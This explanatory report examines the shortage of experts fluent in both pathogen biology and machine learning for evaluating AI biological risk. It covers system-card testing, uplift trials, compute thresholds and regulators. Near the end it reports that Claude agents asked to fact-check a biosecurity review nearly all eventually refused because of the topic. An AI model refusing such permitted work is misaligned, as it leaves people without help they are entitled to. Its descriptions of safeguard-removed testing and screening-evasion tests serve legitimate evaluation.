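An experiment could compare the judgment of pathogen biologists, machine-learning researchers and people who know both subjects. The organisers would sort participants into these groups with a short exam in each subject, because people's own descriptions of their expertise are unreliable. They would also match the groups for years of experience, since the people who know both subjects might otherwise do better just because they were more experienced.

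Everyone would then judge the same set of claims about AI models, such as "this model scores badly on viruses because its developer removed viral data". The organisers would need answers that participants couldn't look up, so they could use unpublished results or plant errors in realistic reports. For example, one report might describe a benchmark that a program could pass by measuring the length of a sequence. Some claims should require knowledge of only biology, some only machine learning and some both.

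Participants would state how likely each claim was to be true. A common way to score such answers is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² across claims, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An answer of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, while an answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The organisers should compare the fluent group's lead on claims that require both subjects with its lead over specialists on claims within their own field, because people who have mastered two subjects may simply be cleverer and have the best average for that reason. If fluent people scored 0.10 better on the combined claims and 0.02 better on the others, the difference of 0.08 would be a reasonable estimate of the benefit of knowing both subjects. Some of the biologists and machine-learning researchers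 should also work in pairs, to test whether two specialists can do as well as one fluent person, and others could work with a chatbot.

The hard part would be finding enough people. Each of two equal-sized groups needs about 16/d² people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would therefore take 64 people per group. Groups of 17, the number of virologists in the later forecasting survey, would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. If the United States has 23 people fluent in both subjects, the lowest of the earlier illustrative figures, the organisers couldn't recruit 64 there even if everyone agreed to take part. If it has 230, they would need more than a quarter of them.

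## Records of model testing: who tests and what goes untested

Developers can't wait for that experiment before releasing a model. They test the model with the experts they have and report the results, along with the model's safeguards, in a document called a system card. These cards are the best public record of how many specialists take part in biological testing, though they contain only what each company chose to publish.

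### Who tests the newest models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed the lower threshold, so its newest tests matter mainly for the higher one.

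Most of the details below come from the card for Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results for that model's successor, released in November 2026.

| Exercise | People and stated background | Time | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, red teaming by experts | Specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity; number not stated | Not stated | How far the weaknesses of the version tested apply to the released model |
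| Mythos 5.1, planning exercise with Frontier Design Group | Five biologists with doctorates, paired with language-model experts | 16 hours | Graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |
| Mythos 5.1, RNA design task from Dyno Therapeutics | 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology, tested since 2018 for comparison | Two to three hours at most | Whether a good score carries over to designing new biological sequences |
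| Mythos 5.2, two planning exercises | 16 participants in each, including a team of experts on viruses that infect bacteria | 16 hours | Whether some problems came from the model or from the software around it |
| GPT-5.5, tests by SecureBio | Automated tests of knowledge and of multi-step tasks | One week's access | Results on the multi-step tasks were less conclusive |

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, estimates that the human tests of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts. It agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't pass the higher threshold, but objects that this conclusion depends too heavily on the subjective ratings of a few people.

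The ratings show why the number of experts matters. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemists, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. With only three chemists, replacing one could completely change the result.

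A larger panel would reduce that problem, but it would not make the top mark easier to award. Anthropic's scale reserves a 4 for insights that few experts could provide, and a reviewer who isn't one of those few may not recognise such an insight.

In the planning exercise, teams had to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, but five teams are too few to show much more. The specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

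In its card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a general-purpose model with extra training in biology, OpenAI credits "industry experts" with helping to design and run tests of the model's useful scientific abilities. OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical capability as High, one level below Critical, its highest risk level.

The most detailed public account available of Google's testing is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is about an older model. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and three other areas. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google described its tests of Gemini 3 Pro only briefly and withheld many of the results. He made the same complaint, less strongly, about Anthropic.

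Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google doesn't specify when outside experts would take part, what they would do or what information they would receive. A reader therefore can't tell from the framework whether any virologists will check a given model, or how many.

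Even the better reports are hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included and left out in three reports from spring 2025, chosen because their documentation was among the most detailed.

### The same few outside testers

SecureBio is involved in much of this work. It helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic and OpenAI use. It also worked with Anthropic on two long virology tasks and supplied a test of whether a model can get around synthesis screening, the checks DNA makers run on customers and their orders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists four SecureBio tests among those OpenAI used, covering virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and "world class biology". SecureBio later tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6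 Sol for OpenAI before their release.

A few other organisations come up repeatedly. Deloitte and Signature Science, the contractor where Turner worked, helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks. Deloitte also graded an earlier Anthropic uplift trial. OpenAI used an unpublished test of practical laboratory knowledge from Gryphon Scientific. In Wiblin's January 2026 interview with Moulange for 80,000 Hours, the organisations recommended to people who wanted to do biological evaluations were SecureBio, RAND, the British and American government institutes, and the safety teams at AI companies.

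None of these records shows that developers looked for other testers and failed to find them, so this concentration is not, on its own, a sign of scarcity. Writing a good virology test takes dozens of specialists, while running it on another model costs little, so a few organisations might do most of the testing even if there were plenty of experts. Sharing testers also lets outsiders compare models from different companies.

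When several developers rely on the same tester, one mistake can affect them all. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a tester has an 80% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a test. If three developers share that tester, there is a 20% chance that the flaw escapes all of them. If each developer has its own tester, and the testers work independently and share their findings, the chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because virologists who trained in similar laboratories tend to miss similar things.

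New testers would help most if their backgrounds differed from those of existing testers. A second organisation that hired SecureBio's former staff and reused its questions would add much less.

### Why novices are the usual subjects

Moulange told Wiblin that uplift studies have concentrated too much on novices as test subjects. One reason is that undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit. The other is that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, built its thresholds around novices.

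Moulange thinks AI most helps people with intermediate expertise, such as doctoral students and specialists in one field, because novices often fail even with help and the most capable groups can already do much of the work. He said most studies of novices had found little meaningful help, though Chan and colleagues describe an important exception, a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks. In Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped little, Claude Opus 4 helped meaningfully, and participants using Claude Opus 4.5 came close to a threshold Anthropic had set in advance.

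In the interview, Wiblin described the idea as an S-shaped curve of success against expertise. A simple version is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of completing a task, and x is a person's skill relative to its difficulty. The table shows how p changes if AI adds 1 to everyone's x. It also shows how many people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. The skill levels are invented.

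| Person | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (x = −4) | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points | About 570 |
| Partly skilled (x = 0) | 50% | 73% | 23 points | About 66 |
| Expert (x = 4) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points | About 1,500 |

If the curve is right, a trial needs nearly nine times as many novices as partly skilled people to detect the same help from AI, so using novices costs more overall even though each one costs less. A small trial that finds no benefit for novices is weak evidence about partly skilled people, who might have gained a great deal.

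But finding 132 partly skilled biologists for two groups is much harder than finding 132 undergraduates. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found in July 2025 that Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported an uplift trial. The trial had 8 to 10 participants per group, recruited through two contractors, and each participant spent up to two days drafting a plan. Anthropic's graders used a detailed scoring guide, which gives more information about each participant than a pass-or-fail grade, but groups of that size can reliably detect only large effects.

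Novices are still worth studying because there are so many of them. In the invented example, AI would produce about 29 extra successes among 1,000 novices who tried the task, but only two or three among 10 partly skilled people. The group that gains most per person can therefore differ from the group that adds most to the total risk. Who gains most also depends on the task. Wiblin suggested that only a state programme might gain from AI on the hardest science, while novices might gain most on the simplest attacks.

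Moulange's middle group includes people who are expert in one part of biology or AI but not in everything a project needs. If few people can combine biology and machine learning, that scarcity may also hold back those who mean harm, and a model that supplies the expertise they lack would weaken that protection. Anthropic's experts rated Mythos 5.1, and the definition of their median rating includes filling gaps in neighbouring fields.

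Testing has begun to move in this direction. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, it also asked its science fellows to attempt a harmful design. The fellows found that they needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers. This supports Moulange's view that people need some expertise to benefit from a model's help.

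### Biological design tools

Biological design tools get much less outside testing than language models. In 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues reported in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that nobody had published a third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. The few published biosecurity studies mainly covered language models. Those studies made different assumptions about which threats mattered, so their results were hard to combine.

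Some developers of design tools do test their own models. The Evo 2 team, for example, checked the effect of leaving out viruses. More than 100 people, many of them academics who build such tools, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate AI systems for safety and security before release. Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed it, note that the signatories also promised to develop evaluation methods together. But they signed as individuals, and the commitment doesn't give university laboratories the money or staff to do the testing.

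Testing after release is less useful for specialised biological tools than for chatbots. According to Moulange, most of these tools already have openly available weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), data and code. A company that finds a problem in its chatbot can change the version everyone uses, but the developer of an open tool can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Testing can prevent access only if it happens before release, so the laboratory needs an assessor by then.

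As with Evo 2, the assessment requires knowledge of both biology and machine learning, and a small academic team may have only one.

General-purpose models are also starting to do the work of design tools. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics asked Mythos 5.1 to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's protein shell would assemble correctly. Using only its own knowledge and reasoning, the model did better than a straightforward application of ESM-2, a model trained specifically on protein sequences. There was no human score, so the result doesn't show how the model would rank against specialists.

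Dyno's other test included a human comparison. Participants had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and then design better ones, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of the 57 people who took part. They knew both machine learning and biology, but not necessarily anything about pathogens. The result suggests that AI can already provide some of the technical skill that employers say is rare. It doesn't show that AI can judge how dangerous a design tool is, because that was not part of the task.

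### From a test score to a real risk

Turner describes his 2026 review as mainly about what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, compared with the virologists' average of 22.1%. Anthropic counts any score at or above that average as notable, but estimating real-world risk from such a score takes several judgements that require different kinds of expertise.

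Someone has to decide whether a test measures what its name suggests. Anthropic plans to drop SecureBio's synthesis-screening test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designed DNA would work biologically. The test's automatic grader can reject valid designs and pass ones that wouldn't function. Noticing this takes a molecular biologist who examines the grading closely, or a programmer who knows what to ask a biologist.

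The tester also has to get the model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic used a version with its safeguards removed for much of its testing, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. That version still sometimes refused, and probably had worse scientific judgement than the released model. In the RNA task, the model had two hours of computing and a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources, measured by the cost of time and computing, and says that more computing would probably have raised the model's score. Machine-learning expertise matters most here, since a virologist might not know that a longer run could change the result.

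Small changes in the software can also change which model scores higher. On an updated version of the virology test, Claude Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 59% to 55%, but on the old version Opus 5 led by 59% to 56%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but someone who saw only one version's results might have concluded that the higher-scoring model was more dangerous.

Testers also need to find out whether a good answer would help a particular person. Mythos 5.1 tended to give optimistic plans that understated practical obstacles until users challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its mistakes. The model rarely invented references, but it sometimes misreported their findings, an error that takes knowledge of the field to catch. The same answer could therefore save an expert a week but mislead a beginner. Measuring this difference takes people who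 can design experiments on human subjects, as well as biologists to grade the results.

Finally, an assessor has to judge whether the help would remove an obstacle to serious harm. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities rather than checking models against a list of known pathogens. A list is easy to apply, but it can miss a new organism assembled from parts of others and make people feel safer than they are. They would start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a contagious disease can do far more damage than a toxin. They draw on decades of work by biologists on which experiments could be misused, though many of the people with that expertise may know little about AI.

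Someone planning an attack would also face obstacles that aren't biological, such as obtaining materials, avoiding the police and keeping a group together. The judgement therefore requires people from security and intelligence as well as virologists. Moulange said people with deep experience in those fields were especially needed. Even someone fluent in both machine learning and pathogen biology would have to rely on others for this part.

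As models improve, more depends on these judgements. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had scored near-perfectly on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, although the Virology Capabilities Test was still an exception. A test that every new model passes can't show whether the newest is more dangerous. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same system card, criticizes the tests for Anthropic's higher threshold for becoming "vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones.

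Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability, and wants Anthropic to say what result would count as crossing the threshold. In the November 2026 exercises, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. The low feasibility scores are reassuring but the increase in time is not, and there is no formula for combining the two measures.

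### Other explanations for the gaps

A lack of experts is only one possible reason for limited testing. The clearest evidence against this explanation comes from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave outside organisations a near-final version to assess for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. But it disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. At least one qualified organisation existed, since SecureBio had already reviewed one of Anthropic's broader risk reports. SecureBio may have been too busy, but the simpler explanation is that Anthropic didn't ask.

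Cost probably explains some of the gaps. Anthropic says it may skip laborious work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That policy would be sensible whether experts were scarce or plentiful but expensive. The increase to 16 participants per exercise for Mythos 5.2 suggests that a company with enough money can find more people when it wants to, at least for some subjects.

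Release schedules limit what experts can test, however many there are. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Ten more biologists could have divided up the work of questioning the model that week, but they couldn't have run an eight-week laboratory study like Active Site's, because laboratory experiments often take a fixed time regardless of staffing.

Secrecy is easier to justify in biology than in most fields because a detailed report could help someone cause harm. But it also keeps qualified outsiders, such as university virologists, from finding mistakes in tests that Google or Anthropic doesn't describe. Developers could show the details to a few vetted reviewers without publishing them. That would require some experts, but mainly a willingness to share.

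The law has required little of developers of biological design tools. A 2023 US order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations, but the government revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act covers powerful general-purpose models but excludes models used only for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues note. A laboratory with no duty to test and no money for testing might release an untested tool even if a qualified assessor were available.

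More experts would help most with enlarging the panels, running trials with partly skilled biologists, and writing new tests. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no new automated test for Anthropic's higher threshold since 28 May 2026. Writing one means finding a hard biological problem that is relevant to serious harm and that a computer can grade, so people fluent in both biology and machine learning would be especially useful. They would also help the academic teams that build design tools, if someone paid for the testing.

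AI can do some of the routine work, but its safeguards interfere. Turner had a group of Claude agents check the facts and figures in his review. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused because the subject was biosecurity, so he finished the checking by hand.

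## Policy cases: where expertise was missing and where it was not

Governments decide which models need testing and what to do about the results. A bad rule is evidence of a shortage of experts only if someone fluent in both fields would probably have written a better one. Public records often show who wrote a document, what they decided and what critics found wrong with it, but they rarely show whether such an expert would have done better.

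### The 10²³ threshold

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies to tell the government how they were testing and protecting their most powerful AI models. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Both thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Secretary of Commerce issued a definition. The order doesn't name its drafters or explain how they chose the numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether a biologist helped choose them.

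An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the total used in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. In a protein model, a token is usually one amino acid, the building block of proteins. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the model during training takes about four more, which gives the 6.

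Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 analysis of nearly a hundred models, identified one above the lower limit and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. The one above the limit was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the limit. Its developers worked at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a biotech company based in China, so an American reporting duty would probably not have applied to them.

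A lower limit for biology made sense because biological models are small. xTrimoPGLM-100B took roughly as much computing as GPT-3, a language model released three years earlier. That was less than a hundredth of the order's general limit. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* pointed out that the lower limit meant closer oversight for biological models than for general-purpose ones.

But training compute is a weak guide to biological danger, because an operation used to train on a plant protein counts the same as one used to train on a virus. About 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large protein database, are viral, and only some of those come from known pathogens. Leaving them all out would barely change the operation count, yet Maiwald and colleagues found that this kind of exclusion makes a model clearly worse at viral proteins. The limit could also miss specialised tools. According to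 Epoch AI, the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. A small tool that predicts one important property well might be more useful to an attacker than a large general model.

The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI estimated that the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences would come to about 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically uses about 10 trillion tokens. Its developer could add every known protein sequence without having to report the model, because proteins would make up only about 12% of the enlarged training data. The language model Galactica-120B had already been trained with more than 10²³ operations on data that included biological databases, but most of its training data was not biological.

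Whoever maintained the limit would also have had to predict how fast the field's use of compute would grow. Epoch AI's first analysis found that compute for biological models was growing 8- to 10-fold a year, fast enough to go from a tenth of the limit to the limit in about a year. *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, later extended the data to more than 360 models and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a marked slowdown.

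The threshold seems more useful as a filter than as a measure of danger. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes such thresholds as a way to pick out models that deserve more scrutiny, and discusses adjusting them as algorithms improve. A company can estimate its operation count before training starts without asking a biologist, which is an advantage for a government with few specialists.

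Someone fluent in both fields would probably have noticed the problem with "primarily", since Galactica came out the year before the order. But a machine-learning researcher could have noticed it without knowing any biology. The 10²³ threshold was harder to get right, because nobody had measured how a biological model's abilities translate into danger, and there is still no benchmark that measures this for protein models. A fluent drafter would have known that the threshold was a guess, but would have had no well-founded number to replace it.

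The order also called for an expert study of AI and biological risk, so its drafters evidently knew they needed better evidence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Two expert reports on different kinds of model

The National Academies published the study two months later as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Its committee concluded that biological design tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, but that any harm from these would probably be local. The tools had only a limited ability to predict what makes an existing pathogen more dangerous. None could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

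RAND published a more worrying report the same year, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) contrast it with the National Academies report. They write that RAND warned that language models were quickly approaching expert-level performance in biology. According to both reports, AI could not yet create a biological threat automatically, and a user would still need substantial expertise. But a government might decide to act if it read only RAND's report, and to keep watching if it read only the National Academies report.

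Published biographies and degrees can help show whether either group lacked expertise in biology or machine learning. The National Academies published biographies of all 12 committee members. At least seven of the RAND authors also worked on a later RAND study, Lee, Worland and colleagues' *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), which lists their degrees.

| Field of highest degree | National Academies committee | RAND authors whose degrees are listed |
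|---|---|---|
| Life or pharmaceutical sciences | 6 | 2 |
| Computer science, engineering or mathematics | 5 | 2 |
| Quantitative biomedical sciences | 1 | 0 |
| Economics, management or security policy | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

The committee and the RAND team were both mixed teams. The committee was more senior and knew more about pathogens. One of its chairs studies tumour viruses, and another member directs virology at a US government laboratory with the highest level of containment. None of the seven RAND authors has a degree in virology, though two have doctorates in genetics and pharmaceutical sciences.

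The committee also knew about language models. One member, Heidi Howard, led Google DeepMind's tests of language models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another, Gigi Kwik Gronvall, had spent several days as an expert research participant for OpenAI.

The committee said little about chatbots because it was asked to study tools trained on biological data. The National Academies excluded general-purpose models from the study but included language models trained or adapted on biological data. Özcan and colleagues say only that the report did not examine either kind in depth. A reader of their summary could easily conclude that the committee had looked at chatbots and found them less worrying, when it had not been asked to assess them.

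More fluent authors would therefore have changed little, but a fluent reader might have helped more by noticing that the reports covered different kinds of model and did not contradict each other. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* avoids the confusion by treating language models as the more immediate threat and design tools as a separate, future one.

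Some of the disagreement goes beyond scope. It is mainly about how people learn laboratory work, so knowledge of machine learning wouldn't settle it. In another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that three language models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They draw on historical cases and conversations with the models, and think safety assessments put too much weight on hands-on know-how that supposedly can't be written down. But in Active Site's laboratory study, novices with AI did no better than those without it, which suggests that good written guidance may not be enough for beginners.

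The boundary between the two reports has also become less useful. The committee did consider that general-purpose models might one day help people use biological tools, and Lee and colleagues have since tested this with seven language models. Many scored around 80% on simple questions about which tool does what, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. When given two published tools to run, the models sometimes succeeded but were unreliable. More biological detail in the instructions didn't consistently help, so even an expert might struggle to predict what to tell a model. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, covers language models and biological tools together.

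Both reports soon became outdated. Scientists have since used genome models to generate new viruses that infect bacteria, which the committee had said no available tool could do. But the committee had allowed for surprises by recommending an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which new datasets or abilities should trigger a fresh assessment. One suggested trigger was a model that could predictably generate a new virus capable of copying itself.

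The committee's strategy also addresses the problem with 10²³, because it treats the availability of good data as the best early sign of a new ability. Data availability follows the biology more closely than an operation count does, but the strategy would be harder to run, because someone with knowledge of both fields would have to decide when a dataset is good enough to matter.

For language models, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer reveal anything about new models. Recent gains were mostly in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risks.

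### Guidance on selling synthetic DNA

In 2010 the US government published voluntary guidance for companies that make DNA to order. It asked them to screen both their customers and the sequences ordered. Edward You represented the FBI in the process. In his essay *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that his colleagues brought deep expertise in biology, public health, policy, national security and the new DNA industry.

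The group had to work out what people were ordering and what they meant to do with it. It made good progress on the first question by listing worrying sequences, but much less on the second, which was about human behaviour. If he could do it again, he would invite more people, including some who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors.

Machine-learning expertise would have helped little at the time. The National Academies date the foundation of modern AI to 2012, two years after the guidance, and biologists took a few more years to adopt it. The missing knowledge was closer to what a bank's fraud team has, such as how to tell when a customer's explanation doesn't fit the order. This is only one participant's view, given 16 years later, and nobody knows whether a logistics expert would have changed the text. But he has no obvious reason to invent a gap in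 his own work.

The government returned to the same problem on 5 November 2026, when the White House released a national screening policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify that the customer and the sequence are legitimate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and the tests for suppliers and equipment.

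NIST will need different experts for screening DNA sequences and for checking customers. It has warned that current screening software might not recognise some new sequences designed by AI. Testing for that weakness takes people who understand both the design tools and what the resulting proteins do. Checking customers, which includes spotting shell companies, takes people who know about fraud and supply chains, and expertise in virology and machine learning would not help much.

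The 2010 guidance lacked legal force as well as expertise, so better advice on customers would have had no effect on a supplier that chose not to screen. In 2026, scientists and companies were still asking Congress to make screening mandatory.

### Government bodies that must judge models

In October 2024 a White House memorandum gave the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several biosecurity duties. According to the National Academies' summary, the institute had to build the capability to lead testing for biosecurity risks and help plan classified tests of chemical and biological threats. It also had to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models, including tests of their ability to speed up the development of biological weapons, and issue guidance on measuring such abilities.

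The institute is part of NIST, which specialises in measurement. The memorandum told the Department of Energy to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities for the classified tests. The government therefore planned to combine knowledge from several agencies rather than rely on the institute to hire everyone it needed. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues described the institute's future under the new administration as uncertain. A plan like this can fail because priorities change, even if the experts are available.

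The UK AI Security Institute also chose to divide the knowledge between the two posts it advertised in 2026. The adverts are good evidence of what the institute thinks it needs, but they don't show whether it filled the posts.

The EU AI Office has a different job because it has had legal powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It must be able to tell when a developer's virology test is poor, though it doesn't necessarily have to write one itself. This ability is close to what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. Özcan and colleagues reported that the Office was forming a network of outside model evaluators, which could supply specialists it doesn't employ. The Office will need fewer experts on biological design tools than one might expect, since the Act excludes models used only for scientific research.

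The 2025 estimate of AI safety workers includes 50 people at the Office. If a tenth of them were biologists, a share assumed here for illustration, the EU would have five people to question every major developer's biological tests. They could probably read the reports but would struggle to cover every branch of virology.

New rules are increasing the demand for experts, though not always for people who can assess AI models. The November screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. An American policy from July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments, including those that arise from computer modelling, but mostly does not restrict purely computational research. Someone who understands both the design and the organism will have to judge when a computer design has become a plan for a prohibited experiment.

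Other proposals would add more work. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate bill that would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI in biotechnology. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers of the most advanced models test for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. That agency would need staff who know enough biology to disagree with Anthropic.

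Governments already rely on volunteers for some of this expertise. The National Academies' call for experts, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*, sought 12 to 15 people for a study committee and five to seven for a workshop. It listed machine learning, computational biology and the life sciences as separate areas, so the Academies were evidently prepared to get the knowledge from different people.

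Volunteers can supply good advice, but many of the people who know how companies test models are employed by those companies. Howard's job at Google DeepMind made her unusually well qualified for the 2025 committee, but it would be a conflict of interest if a regulator asked her to judge a Google model. Regulators therefore have fewer experts to choose from than advisory committees do, because they need people who are independent as well as knowledgeable.

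Özcan and colleagues want governments to involve specialists continuously rather than only in one-off consultations. They point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Scientific Advisory Board regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar standing board would give a regulator access to specialists without having to employ them all, and its members could become familiar with one another's fields. Secondments from laboratories and companies could bring some of the same benefits.

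It is too early to say whether a lack of staff fluent in both fields has led any of the three bodies to a bad decision. The best evidence would be a case in which one of them accepted a biological test and a qualified outsider then showed it was flawed.

### What a few cases can show about cause

This section includes the threshold, the two reports and the DNA guidance because people wrote about their shortcomings. Rules that fluent people got right attract less attention, so these cases can't show how often missing expertise leads to bad policy. If 80% of all policy documents on AI and biology had no fluent author, about 80% of the bad ones would have no fluent author even if fluency made no difference. Finding out whether fluency matters would require comparing good documents with bad ones.

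A single case can still disprove a general claim. The DNA guidance shows that the missing expert is not always a machine-learning researcher, and the National Academies committee shows that a government could assemble people from both fields when it wanted to. A case can also make a cause plausible. Missing expertise may explain the gap left by "primarily", because the example that exposed it was already public and a better-informed drafter could have closed it by changing a few words.

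Even there, the final text doesn't show whether anyone noticed the gap during drafting. Someone may have noticed it, and a colleague may have decided that a simple rule was worth the loophole, in which case hiring another expert would not have helped. NIST could collect better evidence as it writes the screening standards by recording which specialists proposed each change, which changes it rejected, and why. It could later check whether the rejected changes would have prevented any problems.

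## What cross-training, joint hiring and mixed teams have achieved

Several organisations now train people who know biology or machine learning to work with both. Most of the biosecurity programmes started in late 2025 or 2026, so they have published much more about what they offer than about what their graduates went on to do.

### Short research fellowships

ERA, which runs research fellowships on AI risk in Cambridge, England, started one on AI and biosecurity with a local nonprofit, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* offered eight weeks of funded, full-time research to anyone aged 18 or over with a background in policy, the life sciences, public health or machine learning. The second round, in summer 2026, was for ten weeks and offered pay at a rate of £34,125 a year, or about £6,560 in total, plus housing and some meals, according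 to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026).

Each fellow spends the eight weeks on a research project, with help from an outside mentor and an ERA research manager, and attends workshops on research skills. ERA said fellows would build deep expertise in both fields, but eight weeks is very short for that. Collins spent years among physicists before he could argue with them about their work, and Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to diagnose an undocumented laboratory failure takes years. A fellowship can more plausibly teach a virologist how machine-learning researchers argue and which of them to consult.

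Grace Braithwaite, who co-founded the Hub, wrote in spring 2026 that around half of the first cohort were already in biosecurity jobs. The fellowship had ended only in March. She didn't say how many fellows there were. If six of 12 had jobs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 25% to 75%. She also called the cohort very impressive, so some of them would probably have found such jobs without the fellowship, and the jobs may not involve AI.

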